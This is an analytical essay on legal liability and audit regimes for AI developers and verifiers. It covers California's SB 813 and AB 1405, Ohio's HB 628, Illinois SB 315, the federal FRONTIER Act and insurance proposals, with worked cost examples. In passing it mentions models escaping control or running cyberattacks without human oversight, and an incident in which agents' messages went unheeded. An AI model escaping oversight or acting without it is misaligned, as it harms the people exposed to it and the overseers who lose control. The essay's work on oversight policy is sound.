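Section 8898.4(b) applies to suits over harm from an AI system. If someone has audited the system in accordance with a standard "identified under this chapter", that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An audit therefore does not decide the case by itself, whether it is favourable or unfavourable to the developer.

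The clause probably changes little, because Californian courts generally admit relevant evidence anyway, and compliance with a recognised standard has long been relevant to whether a defendant took reasonable care. Its main effect may be to stop plaintiffs from arguing that the jury should not hear about an audit at all. The clause makes the fact of an audit relevant, but it does not settle whether the contents of the report are admissible. A report is a statement made outside court, so the side that relies on it may have to call the auditor as a witness, and the auditor could then face days of cross-examination even if they are not liable for damages.

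A plaintiff can use an audit as well. If the auditor listed a fault and the developer didn't fix it, the report is good evidence of carelessness. If the developer never commissioned an audit, a plaintiff can argue under Hand's inequality that an audit would have been cheap compared with the harm. The Business Software Alliance has some reason to worry, although plaintiffs could have made the same argument before SB 813.

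Courts will also have to decide which standards count. The July text referred to standards that the commission would publish. Legislators abolished the commission but kept a version of the clause. The final law only tells the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and a standard that the agency only considered may not qualify.

It is also unclear whether METR's kind of work counts as an audit. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, whereas IVOs are supposed to be experts in the risks of AI models. Anthropic made the same distinction in its letter of support. Section 8898.4(b) uses the word "audit" alone, so a court could read it to include or exclude METR's work.

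### One accident under each version

Suppose a warehouse company's forklifts run on a general-purpose AI model that a state-approved verifier has certified. In March, the developer's tests show that the model sometimes fails to detect crouching people. The developer schedules a fix for June and does not tell the verifier. The warehouse company sees two near misses and keeps the forklifts running. In May, a forklift hits a customer who is crouching to tie his shoelace. His medical costs and lost earnings total $3 million, and he sues the developer and the warehouse company.

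Under the affirmative defence of March 2025, both companies could have relied on the certificate. The customer would have had to prove that they injured him intentionally, and delaying a fix for three months is not intentional injury. He would have borne the 3 million loss himself, less whatever his own insurance paid. The text did not limit the defence to developers, so if he had sued the verifier, it might have used the defence too. The attorney general could have revoked the verifier's designation, but that would not have compensated him.

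The May 2025 presumption protected only the developer, so the customer could have sued the warehouse company in the usual way. If he had sued the developer, he could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and the March test results would almost certainly have been enough. A plaintiff alleging negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have added little to his burden. The presumption also covered only reasonable care, which is not at issue in a strict liability claim over a defective product.

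Ordinary law would have applied under the January 2026 version. It also applies under the signed law, which adds the clause on audits. The developer can tell the jury that it passed an audit, and the customer can reply that the developer later learned of the fault and kept quiet.

| Version of SB 813 | What the customer must prove against the developer | Who probably bears the 3 million dollars |
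|---|---|---|
| March 2025: affirmative defence | Intentional misconduct | The customer |
| May 2025: presumption of reasonable care | Negligence, with evidence that overcomes the presumption, or a defective product | The developer and the warehouse company |
| January 2026: no protection | Negligence or a defective product | The developer and the warehouse company |
| Signed law: audit is relevant evidence | Negligence or a defective product, with the audit as evidence for either side | The developer and the warehouse company |

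McNerney made the bigger change in April 2025, when he removed the affirmative defence. The presumption he dropped the following January would have given developers much less protection.

### The case for protecting audited developers

A developer that wants to be careful does not know what a jury will later consider careful enough. If certified developers were protected, it would know in advance. Protection could also make care more rewarding when juries are bad at telling careful defendants from careless ones. In the example of Fischel's formula, juries make careless defendants pay $10 million nine times in ten and careful ones eight times in ten, so care saves only $1 million on average.

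Now suppose that certified developers pay nothing, and that verifiers certify 90 percent of careful developers and a fraction $b$ of careless ones. The reward for care, in millions of dollars, becomes

$$10 \times \left[(1-b) \times 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.8\right].$$

If verifiers certify only a tenth of careless developers, care is worth 7.3 million. Protection gives better incentives than ordinary liability as long as verifiers reject more than one careless developer in five. But if juries are more discerning and make careful developers pay in only two cases out of ten, care is worth 7 million without any certificates. Verifiers would then have to reject more than four careless developers in five for protection to give better incentives than ordinary liability.

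So protection makes most sense if juries are poor judges of AI developers and verifiers are good ones. Juries may well be poor judges, because there are few settled standards. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Under that arrangement, the pollution auditors in Gujarat caught at most about one violator in eight. With verifiers that lenient, protection would worsen developers' incentives even if juries judged poorly. Protection would be easier to justify if someone other than the developer chose and paid the verifier.

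Supporters of protection also point out that a voluntary scheme needs to give developers a reason to join. The federal SAFETY Act offers a similar bargain to sellers of anti-terrorism technology, although under that law the government does the certifying. Since SB 813 lost its legal protection, the main reasons to hire an IVO have been reputation and some help in front of a jury. Fathom believes companies will want the market advantage. The advocacy groups that opposed the 2025 bill preferred compulsory regulation, which needs no reward. Illinois legislators took that approach in 2026, voting to require annual audits of large frontier developers.

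Private experts can also revise a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which is a good reason to have expert verifiers. But they could write the same standards even if the law didn't protect developers from lawsuits. As the Consumer Attorneys suggested, a court could then use a good standard as evidence of reasonable care and ignore a bad one.

### The case against

Protection from lawsuits does not reduce the losses from accidents that still happen. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff objected that immunity makes injured people bear losses they are not responsible for, and the forklift customer would have been one of them. Ball's narrower proposal would have let him sue, because nobody misused the model. But if a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the criminal probably could not pay, and under Ball's proposal the hospital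 could recover from the developer only by proving something worse than ordinary carelessness. A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring certified developers to buy insurance that pays victims without proof of fault, but SB 813 did not include this requirement.

The staff also expected verifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. To deter this, the bill let the attorney general revoke a verifier's designation, for example after a certified model caused significant harm. This threat may be too weak. Suppose a designation is worth 20 million dollars to a verifier, and leniency wins it a client worth 1 million dollars a year but raises the yearly chance of losing the designation by one percentage point. Leniency then costs the verifier 200,000 dollars a year on average, a fifth of what it earns. Inspections could catch lenient verifiers without waiting for a disaster,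 which would make revocation much more likely, but the bill gave the attorney general little information beyond the verifiers' own reports.

A certificate can also weaken the developer's incentives after it is issued. Suppose that fixing the forklift model in March instead of June costs 200,000 dollars, and that waiting creates a 10 percent chance of the 3 million dollar accident. Waiting then causes an expected harm of 300,000 dollars, so a careful developer would fix the model at once. But a developer interested only in its own costs compares the 200,000 with

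$$w \times \$300{,}000,$$

where $w$ is the victim's chance of winning in court. It will fix the model promptly only if $w$ is more than two thirds. With the March test results in evidence, ordinary law probably meets that condition. Under the affirmative defence $w$ was close to zero.

The warehouse company would have had even worse incentives. The staff noted that deployers would have a reason not to investigate a certified system, because what they learned might make their conduct look intentional.

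The 2025 bill required verifiers to decertify models that fell short of their requirements, so supporters could reply that a verifier would keep monitoring the model and withdraw the certificate if the developer stopped taking care. But a verifier that has not heard about the March tests cannot respond to them, and the defence applied as long as the certificate was in force on the day of the injury.

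These objections seem decisive against the March 2025 affirmative defence, which protected almost everyone from almost any claim in exchange for a certificate that the developer paid for. They are much weaker against a shield limited to misuse by others, with exceptions for recklessness and deceit. The May 2025 presumption did little harm to victims, but for the same reason it gave developers little certainty.

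### Ohio's HB 628

Ohio legislators have proposed stronger protection than the version California dropped in January 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would have the attorney general license IVOs, each for particular risks, but developers would not have to use one. If a licensed IVO had verified the model for the type of risk that led to the plaintiff's injury, the court would have to presume that the defendant was not liable. The bill was still a proposal when TechNet cited it to the California Assembly in the summer of 2026.

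To overcome the presumption, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The evidence would have to show that the defendant did at least one of these things, and that this was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the injury:

- It engaged in intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct.
- It obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions.
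- It did not keep to what it had told the IVO.
- It failed to meet a condition of the verification.
- It did not disclose new risks or other information that the IVO required.
- It did not carry out a correction that the IVO had prescribed.

Ordinary negligence is not on the list. A developer that carelessly skipped a test, without breaking any promise to its IVO, would owe nothing even if the plaintiff had overwhelming proof of carelessness. So the presumption works like immunity from negligence claims, with exceptions. It also appears to cover strict liability, because it is a presumption against liability in general, not just a presumption of reasonable care.

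The forklift customer would have a reasonable chance against the developer in Ohio, because it hid the March results from the IVO. He would still have to show by clear and convincing evidence that hiding them led to his injury, presumably because the IVO would have demanded an earlier fix. His claim against the warehouse company would be harder, because he would need to prove that it was reckless unless it had agreed to report near misses to the IVO. If the developer had never run the March tests, he might recover nothing from either company.

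The exceptions encourage developers to be open with their IVOs. A developer that reported the March results immediately would keep its protection, provided it made any corrections the IVO ordered. The IVO would in effect decide whether the fix could wait until June. This partly addresses the concern that developers stop taking care after certification, but it relies heavily on the IVO's judgment.

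The bill's main threat to a careless IVO is losing its licence. The attorney general "shall revoke" the licence if a verified model causes a material harm of the type the IVO seeks to prevent. The IVO does not have to be at fault, so it could lose its licence over the forklift accident even though the developer had deceived it. The attorney general may first let the IVO correct the problem if the public interest requires it.

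This is a form of strict liability in which the IVO can lose its business but pays the victim nothing. Like the judgment-proof evaluator, it loses the same amount whether the accident costs $3 million or $3 billion. Revocation could also hurt the IVO's other clients, since the presumption depends on verification by a licensed body. If one IVO had verified most of the large developers, an attorney general might hesitate to revoke its license, as prosecutors spared KPMG after Andersen's collapse. An IVO might also refuse to verify the riskiest models, where outside scrutiny is most useful, because a single accident could put it out of business.

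Someone hurt by a verified model in Ohio might try to sue the IVO instead of the developer. The bill does not mention such suits. Its presumption covers civil actions for injuries caused by a verified model, without specifying which defendants may use it. A careless IVO could therefore try to claim it too. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the presumption to developers and deployers.

### AB 1405 and the liability of auditors

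Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which both laws define in the same way. AB 1405 does not require any developer to have an audit.

Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Their reports to the client must cover the results, the evidence for them and possible remedies for any deficiencies. The reports must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years.

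The law also sets rules on independence. An auditor may not examine its own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though it may accept reasonable pay for the audit. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while taking part in its audit. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from working for a client for a year after the audit, but the final text does not include this restriction. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following the rules of their own profession.

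Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate. The agency can remove an auditor from the register, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 neither gives victims a new right to sue auditors nor protects auditors from suits under existing law. *Bily* would still prevent most outsiders from suing a careless auditor for financial losses. A person with a physical injury could rely on the principles in section 324A of the *Restatement* but would face the same problems of proof as before.

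The new rules could still help a plaintiff. A jury can learn from them what an AI auditor should have done, and the ten years of records may show whether the auditor did it. California courts also presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. A plaintiff might argue that AB 1405 is such a statute. An auditor would probably reply that legislators meant to protect clients and the state, and that the plaintiff must first establish a duty of care in any case.

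The agency is less likely to have a claim like the insurance commissioner's in *Quackenbush*, because under AB 1405 the report goes to the client and no one has to file it with the state.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and TechEquity Action, which had opposed SB 813's liability shield, supported AB 1405 because it set basic ethical and transparency rules for a new trade. Anthropic and Fathom also supported it. The Business Software Alliance, TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it, mainly because they thought AI auditing was too immature for a general system of this kind. The final votes on 30 August were 29 to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 6 in the Assembly.

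In a letter on AB 1405 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, TechNet, the Chamber and two other trade groups had nevertheless asked for a framework that exposed auditors to "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. Developers have an interest in this because they pay for audits and would like to recover their money if the work is poor. The groups also wrote that shareholders, the public and the courts need to be able to rely on audit reports. AB 1405 provides for reputational consequences through its public register but leaves damages to the courts.

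Auditors may benefit most from the duty to disclose what they could not examine. An auditor that receives only the developer's own risk report would have to record that fact, and could later use the record to show a court that it never claimed to have checked anything else.

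## Audit mandates in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act: losing a licence instead of paying damages

California's 2026 laws let developers avoid audits altogether, but Illinois made audits compulsory on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already required large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, but Illinois was the first state to add a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley presents this as a shift from self-reporting to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

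### What Illinois requires

The duty falls on "large frontier developers", which must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

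Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which slightly overstates what they cover. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance. A developer with an undemanding framework could probably follow it fully, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the act covers, the maximum penalties equal 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine developers up to 3 percent. A developer that expected an audit to uncover something expensive might find it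 cheaper to pay the fine, although skipping a compulsory audit would look very bad in a later lawsuit.

McDermott notes that the act creates no private right of action, so victims cannot sue for a breach of the act itself. That alone does not stop them from suing a developer or an auditor for ordinary negligence. Illinois courts generally accept the breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness, which could help victims suing a developer that skipped its audit. It would help much less against an auditor that did the work badly, because victims would still have to prove a duty of care and causation.

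### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill in the same month. Their earlier discussion draft, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a shorter bill that overrides fewer state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

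The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. It provides for a yearly compliance audit of "large" developers. "Very large" developers also need a continuing assessment by an IVO.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending in three years |
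| Main question | Did the developer substantially follow its own published framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Reviewer | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Protection from lawsuits | None | Nearly complete for catastrophic harm |

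The compliance auditor reports any material departures from the framework, the reasons for them, the state of the developer's internal controls, and the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the outcome. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to federal officials and to any state attorney general who has asked for such reports.

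An IVO has a harder job and more power. It sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the conclusions first. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's October review. The IVO must describe anything it was unable to examine. Its lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the rules. These are mostly promises about the IVO's own conduct, which an honest evaluator can keep, and they do not guarantee that no disaster will occur.

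The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is probably too lenient. Suppose the invented model, with its 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $2 billion of harm, brings its users $10 billion of benefits a year. Its expected harm is $2 million a year, so it passes easily. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $200,000 on tests that would halve the risk, although refusing is careless by Hand's inequality. A court should therefore not treat a favourable IVO assessment as proof of reasonable care. The standard is demanding only when the possible harm is enormous or the benefits are small.

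King, who supports the bill, criticises its thresholds. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still stay out of the top category if it had no revenue. The government can also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train dangerous models with fewer operations could escape the law entirely.

The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and King urged the House to bring it to a vote. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

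### How an IVO loses its licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan is misleading, if the IVO's methods become obsolete, or if the IVO seriously departs from its plan, loses its independence or breaks its other duties under the bill.

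The remaining ground for revocation concerns the models themselves. The Under Secretary would have to work through these questions:

1. Did models that the IVO verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation? If they did not, this ground does not apply, even if there was an accident.
2. Did the IVO identify the relevant weakness in one of its official reports?
3. Did it recommend corrective actions that would have been adequate?
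4. Did the failure happen because the developer did not carry out those actions, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's work?

The IVO has to prove the last three. If it cannot, it loses its licence, however careful it was. For example, a developer's monitoring system might not cover AI agents in internal tests, and the Under Secretary might decide that this left the risk unacceptably high.

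| What the IVO did | What the developer did | The IVO's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Worked carefully but missed the gap | Nothing | Lost |
| Warned the developer in a phone call, but not in a report | Nothing | Lost |
| Reported the gap and recommended a fix that was too weak | Carried out the fix | Lost |
| Reported the gap and recommended an adequate fix | Ignored it | Kept |
| Reported the gap and recommended an adequate fix | Began at once but had not finished | Unclear |

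The Ohio bill would revoke a verifier's licence after a harmful accident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could act without an accident, on a near miss or on evidence from another assessment. An IVO could also keep its licence after a disaster if the precautions had been good and the developer had been unlucky. That is fairer than the Ohio rule, but it requires an official to decide, shortly after a disaster, that the risk had been acceptable.

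The word "verified" could also cause trouble, because the bill does not define it and an IVO mainly assesses a company's practices. An IVO that had submitted only criticism could argue that it never verified the model.

### Why an IVO would warn early and often

A warning protects the IVO only if the developer had a chance to act on it, so the IVO has a good reason to warn the developer quickly. The bill also requires an IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If the danger is imminent, the IVO must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development or use.

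The IVO also has a reason to warn about almost everything. Let $p$ be the chance that a suspected weakness is real and that the Under Secretary later discovers it, $V$ the value of the licence, and $c$ what a warning costs the IVO. Warning pays whenever

$$p \times V > c.$$

If the licence is worth $20 million and a warning costs $50,000 in extra work, the IVO should warn whenever $p$ is above 0.25 percent. Suppose the recommended fix would cost the developer $5 million, and the weakness, if real, would add $2 million of expected harm. A 0.25 percent chance that the weakness is real justifies spending only $5,000 on a fix. But the IVO does not pay for the fix, and it will tend to recommend the strongest remedy it can think of because it loses its licence if the remedy proves inadequate.

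Like evaluators who fear lawsuits, IVOs could list so many warnings that the one important warning is hard to find. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by requiring IVOs to rank their warnings and say how likely each one is to matter.

Commercial pressure pushes the other way, because a developer chooses its IVO and can replace it. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants an IVO known to be slow or incompetent. But developers may also avoid an IVO that often raises alarms. If a warning carries a 20 percent chance of losing a client worth $5 million, it costs the IVO another $1 million on average, and the threshold for warning rises to just over 5 percent. The two pressures might roughly cancel out, but nobody designed them to, and the balance would vary between IVOs.

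The bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the advice. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets fines for failing to answer or misrepresenting the response, but not for openly declining a recommendation. The Under Secretary may write rules that make some corrective actions mandatory. Without such rules, an IVO could save its licence by warning about a danger, and the developer could leave that danger in place unless it was serious enough for an emergency order.

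Still, ignoring a written warning is risky for a developer. The public can read a redacted version, and a plaintiff can ask a court for the rest. OpenAI said after the Hugging Face incident that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. That would be much harder to say if an IVO had reported the messages and the company had replied with a signed plan.

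### Immunity for IVOs

In nearly all catastrophic accidents, the IVO pays no damages. Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act makes a licensed IVO immune from suit under federal and state law for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. This provision may matter more to victims than anything else in the section, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office omits it.

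The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, must sue in federal court, and cannot demand the IVO's documents until the court has ruled on any early motion to dismiss. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules has not committed wilful misconduct.

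Someone who loses only property cannot use the exception. If an IVO took a bribe to approve a model that then destroyed the computer systems of several hospital chains, the hospitals could not sue the IVO, though prosecutors could still charge its staff.

The immunity also appears to block claims by the developer, although clients have traditionally had the strongest claims against careless auditors. A developer that paid for a worthless assessment, followed it and then owed billions could not recover any of that from the IVO. The trade associations that wanted California to hold negligent auditors legally responsible have reason to dislike this part of the bill.

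An IVO's immunity also depends on the size of the accident. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. On the most natural reading, an IVO is immune if a model's cyberattack does $1.1 billion of damage but not if it does $900 million. An IVO could therefore have a reason to argue that the damage was greater than the victims claim.

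Compliance auditors have no such protection. After a catastrophe involving a very large developer, victims could sue the firm that checked whether the company had followed its framework, but not the IVO that had judged the framework adequate. This is backwards if the aim is to hold people responsible for the judgments that matter most. The immunity might also encourage one firm to do both jobs, because it covers claims against a licensed IVO over any model the IVO has assessed, apparently including claims about the IVO's compliance audit.

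The bill leaves the developer liable. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years must hire an IVO, so the developer can probably pay for many accidents. If the harm is larger than the developer can afford, the IVO's immunity matters most when the IVO is a big consulting company, which the bill would protect as fully as a small non-profit.

### Fines for developers, revocation for IVOs

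The bill treats developers and verifiers very differently.

| Conduct | Who faces the sanction | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skips its compliance audit or refuses an IVO access | Developer | $1 million for each day |
| Developer disobeys an emergency order | Developer | $10 million for each day; if wilful, also a criminal fine and up to 10 years in prison |
| IVO does a careless assessment | IVO | Loss of licence |
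| IVO knowingly misrepresents something in a report | IVO | Loss of licence |

A developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million, enough to matter even to a very large company. An IVO faces no fines under section 5, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. The PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors, can fine a firm and let it keep working. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, unable to fine an IVO for a moderate failure, would have to revoke its licence or find no violation, and would probably find no violation in doubtful cases.

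### What would happen to state law

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. King describes this as affecting new state rules, but the summary from Trahan's office names existing laws as targets, including Illinois SB 315. The words "adopt or enforce" support the summary's reading, so if Congress passes the bill soon, the Illinois audits may never begin.

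The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so a victim could still sue a developer for negligence or over a defective product. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive too, because neither requires developers to have an audit. For the same reason, the Act probably would not stop Ohio from giving developers its proposed presumption against liability. If one verifier held both an Ohio and a federal licence, a person harmed in a catastrophe could find that the developer is presumed not liable and the verifier is immune. Congress could prevent this by barring states from shielding a developer whose verifier has federal immunity.

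### The White House accord

Six companies have meanwhile promised audits without a statute. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

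The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report, and it would have kept the same promise as a developer that commissioned a thorough review. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her criticism is right. Auditors in the Gujarat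 experiment worked under far more detailed rules and still filed false reports, because the factories chose and paid them.

The FRONTIER Act would address some of her complaints. It would ban financial interests between a developer and its compliance auditor, give the auditor a right to see records, and require the audit report to describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest. California's AB 1405 will stop auditors from examining their own work, but its register does not open until 2029. Auditors that developers hire this month will start work well before either set of rules could apply to them.

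A company that breaks the accord faces no fine, and its auditor has no licence that could be revoked. But state attorneys general are already suing OpenAI over what they call unfounded safety claims, and a company that advertised an independent audit but bought a superficial one could face a similar suit. The accord gives auditors no immunity, so they would remain liable under ordinary law unless their contracts provide otherwise. An auditor might well ask the developer for an indemnity, and the accord's reported terms do not prevent this.

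### The Assure Act

On 7 December 2026, California legislators announced the Assure Act, a bill that would go further than any of these. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Wall Street Journal report (*California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026).

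An auditor who works inside a company can notice things that never appear in a six-monthly report, such as an on-call team that dismisses an alarm. Having an auditor on site would probably have helped at OpenAI in June. But working inside the company would also make the auditor easier to sue, just as TÜV Rheinland became easier to sue because it had checked PIP's purchasing department. The bill should therefore specify what auditors must check and who pays if they miss something.

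The FRONTIER Act, if passed, would probably override the duty to accept auditors. The power to halt training might survive, since emergency orders are not among the three areas in section 9, but a developer would certainly challenge it.

### Why developers accept audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House accord, and Anthropic also supported California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The light burden of the audits helps explain their support. A compliance audit checks a developer against its own framework. The fee is tiny next to a billion dollars of development spending, and the developer already has most of the documents. A compulsory audit also applies to rivals, so a careful company that pays for outside scrutiny no longer loses time to a careless one.

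A favourable report also helps a developer, because customers may ask for one and, in California, the developer can show a jury that it passed an audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also follow one federal regime instead of several state ones. King argues that contradictory state rules could force companies to build separate products for different states.

The companies may still be sincere about safety. Anthropic, for example, gave METR more access than any law required. But developers have less reason to welcome an IVO that can judge their framework inadequate and report directly to the government, and their support for audits in general is weak evidence that they would support one with those powers.

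Trade associations have been more hostile. They thought AI auditing was too immature even for AB 1405, which requires no audits, and their objection applies more strongly to laws that do. If competent auditors are scarce, a mandate may mostly create work for incompetent auditors. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by delaying the IVO requirement until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that can take on a client.

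### Licences compared with damages

That delay also guards against a boycott like that of the credit-rating agencies in 2010. If no organisation applies for an IVO licence, the duty to hire one never begins, and developers can keep releasing models. The immunity also makes a refusal less likely. The compliance audit, by contrast, is due one year after the bill becomes law even if no one is willing to do it, and its auditors have no immunity. If accounting firms refused, developers would break the law through no fault of their own, and Congress would come under pressure to waive the requirement or protect the auditors too.

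Legislators have other reasons to prefer licence sanctions. Like the PCAOB, a regulator of verifiers can act before anyone is hurt, and it does not have to trace a victim's loss to a particular mistake. It can also employ specialists, whereas a jury has to learn the subject during the trial.

That last advantage matters most for the verifier's incentives. The evaluator in the earlier example could halve the chance of a disaster by spending $200,000 a year on extra tests, but would save at most $30,000 a year in expected damages. Suppose it also has a licence worth $20 million. If the government revoked licences only after disasters, the tests would save the evaluator another $10,000 a year by cutting the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. But if inspectors caught one careless verifier in twenty each year, skipping the tests would cost the evaluator an average of $1 million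 a year, so it would pay for them.

So revocation works much better than damages if the regulator inspects often, but loses that advantage if the regulator waits for a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. A second IVO could repeat the first one's work, as engineers repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. The bill does not say how often this should happen, and a new office with a small staff might rarely order one.

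A threat to revoke also has to be believable. Probably only a handful of companies would count as very large developers, so there would be enough business for only a few IVOs. If one IVO assessed three of the biggest developers, revoking its licence would leave all three without the assessment the law requires. With only two or three IVOs available, an Under Secretary would have even more reason to hold back than the prosecutors who spared KPMG.

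The law can also combine damages with licensing, as it does for financial auditors. Congress could keep the revocation rule, add fines for lesser failures and limit the immunity to IVOs that had done careful work. It could also let people who lose property sue over wilful misconduct. These changes would leave a small, honest evaluator almost as well protected as under the present bill, while removing protection from one that took bribes.

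## Private liability insurance: insurers as auditors who pay for mistakes

A liability insurer pays for its customer's accidents, up to a limit, whereas a careless verifier may lose its licence or reputation but rarely has to pay for the accident it failed to prevent. For that reason, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that insurers should do the work that other proposals give to IVOs. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurers would judge the risk, using their own specialists or an outside evaluator, and could require a developer to fix a problem before providing further cover.

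An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. But an IVO earns its fee whether it is right or wrong, and a developer that can choose its IVO has a reason to choose a lenient one. Supporters of IVOs answer that regulators can revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess verifiers on technical questions would need them much less.

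In the earlier example of the invented model, $200,000 of extra tests a year would halve a 0.1 percent chance of a $2 billion disaster, but would save the evaluator and its insurer only $15,000. An insurer that had sold the developer $500 million of cover would save

$$0.0005 \times \$500{,}000{,}000 = \$250{,}000,$$

and would gain by paying for the tests itself. With less than $400 million of cover, though, it would save less than the tests cost. Weil's argument therefore depends on large policies.

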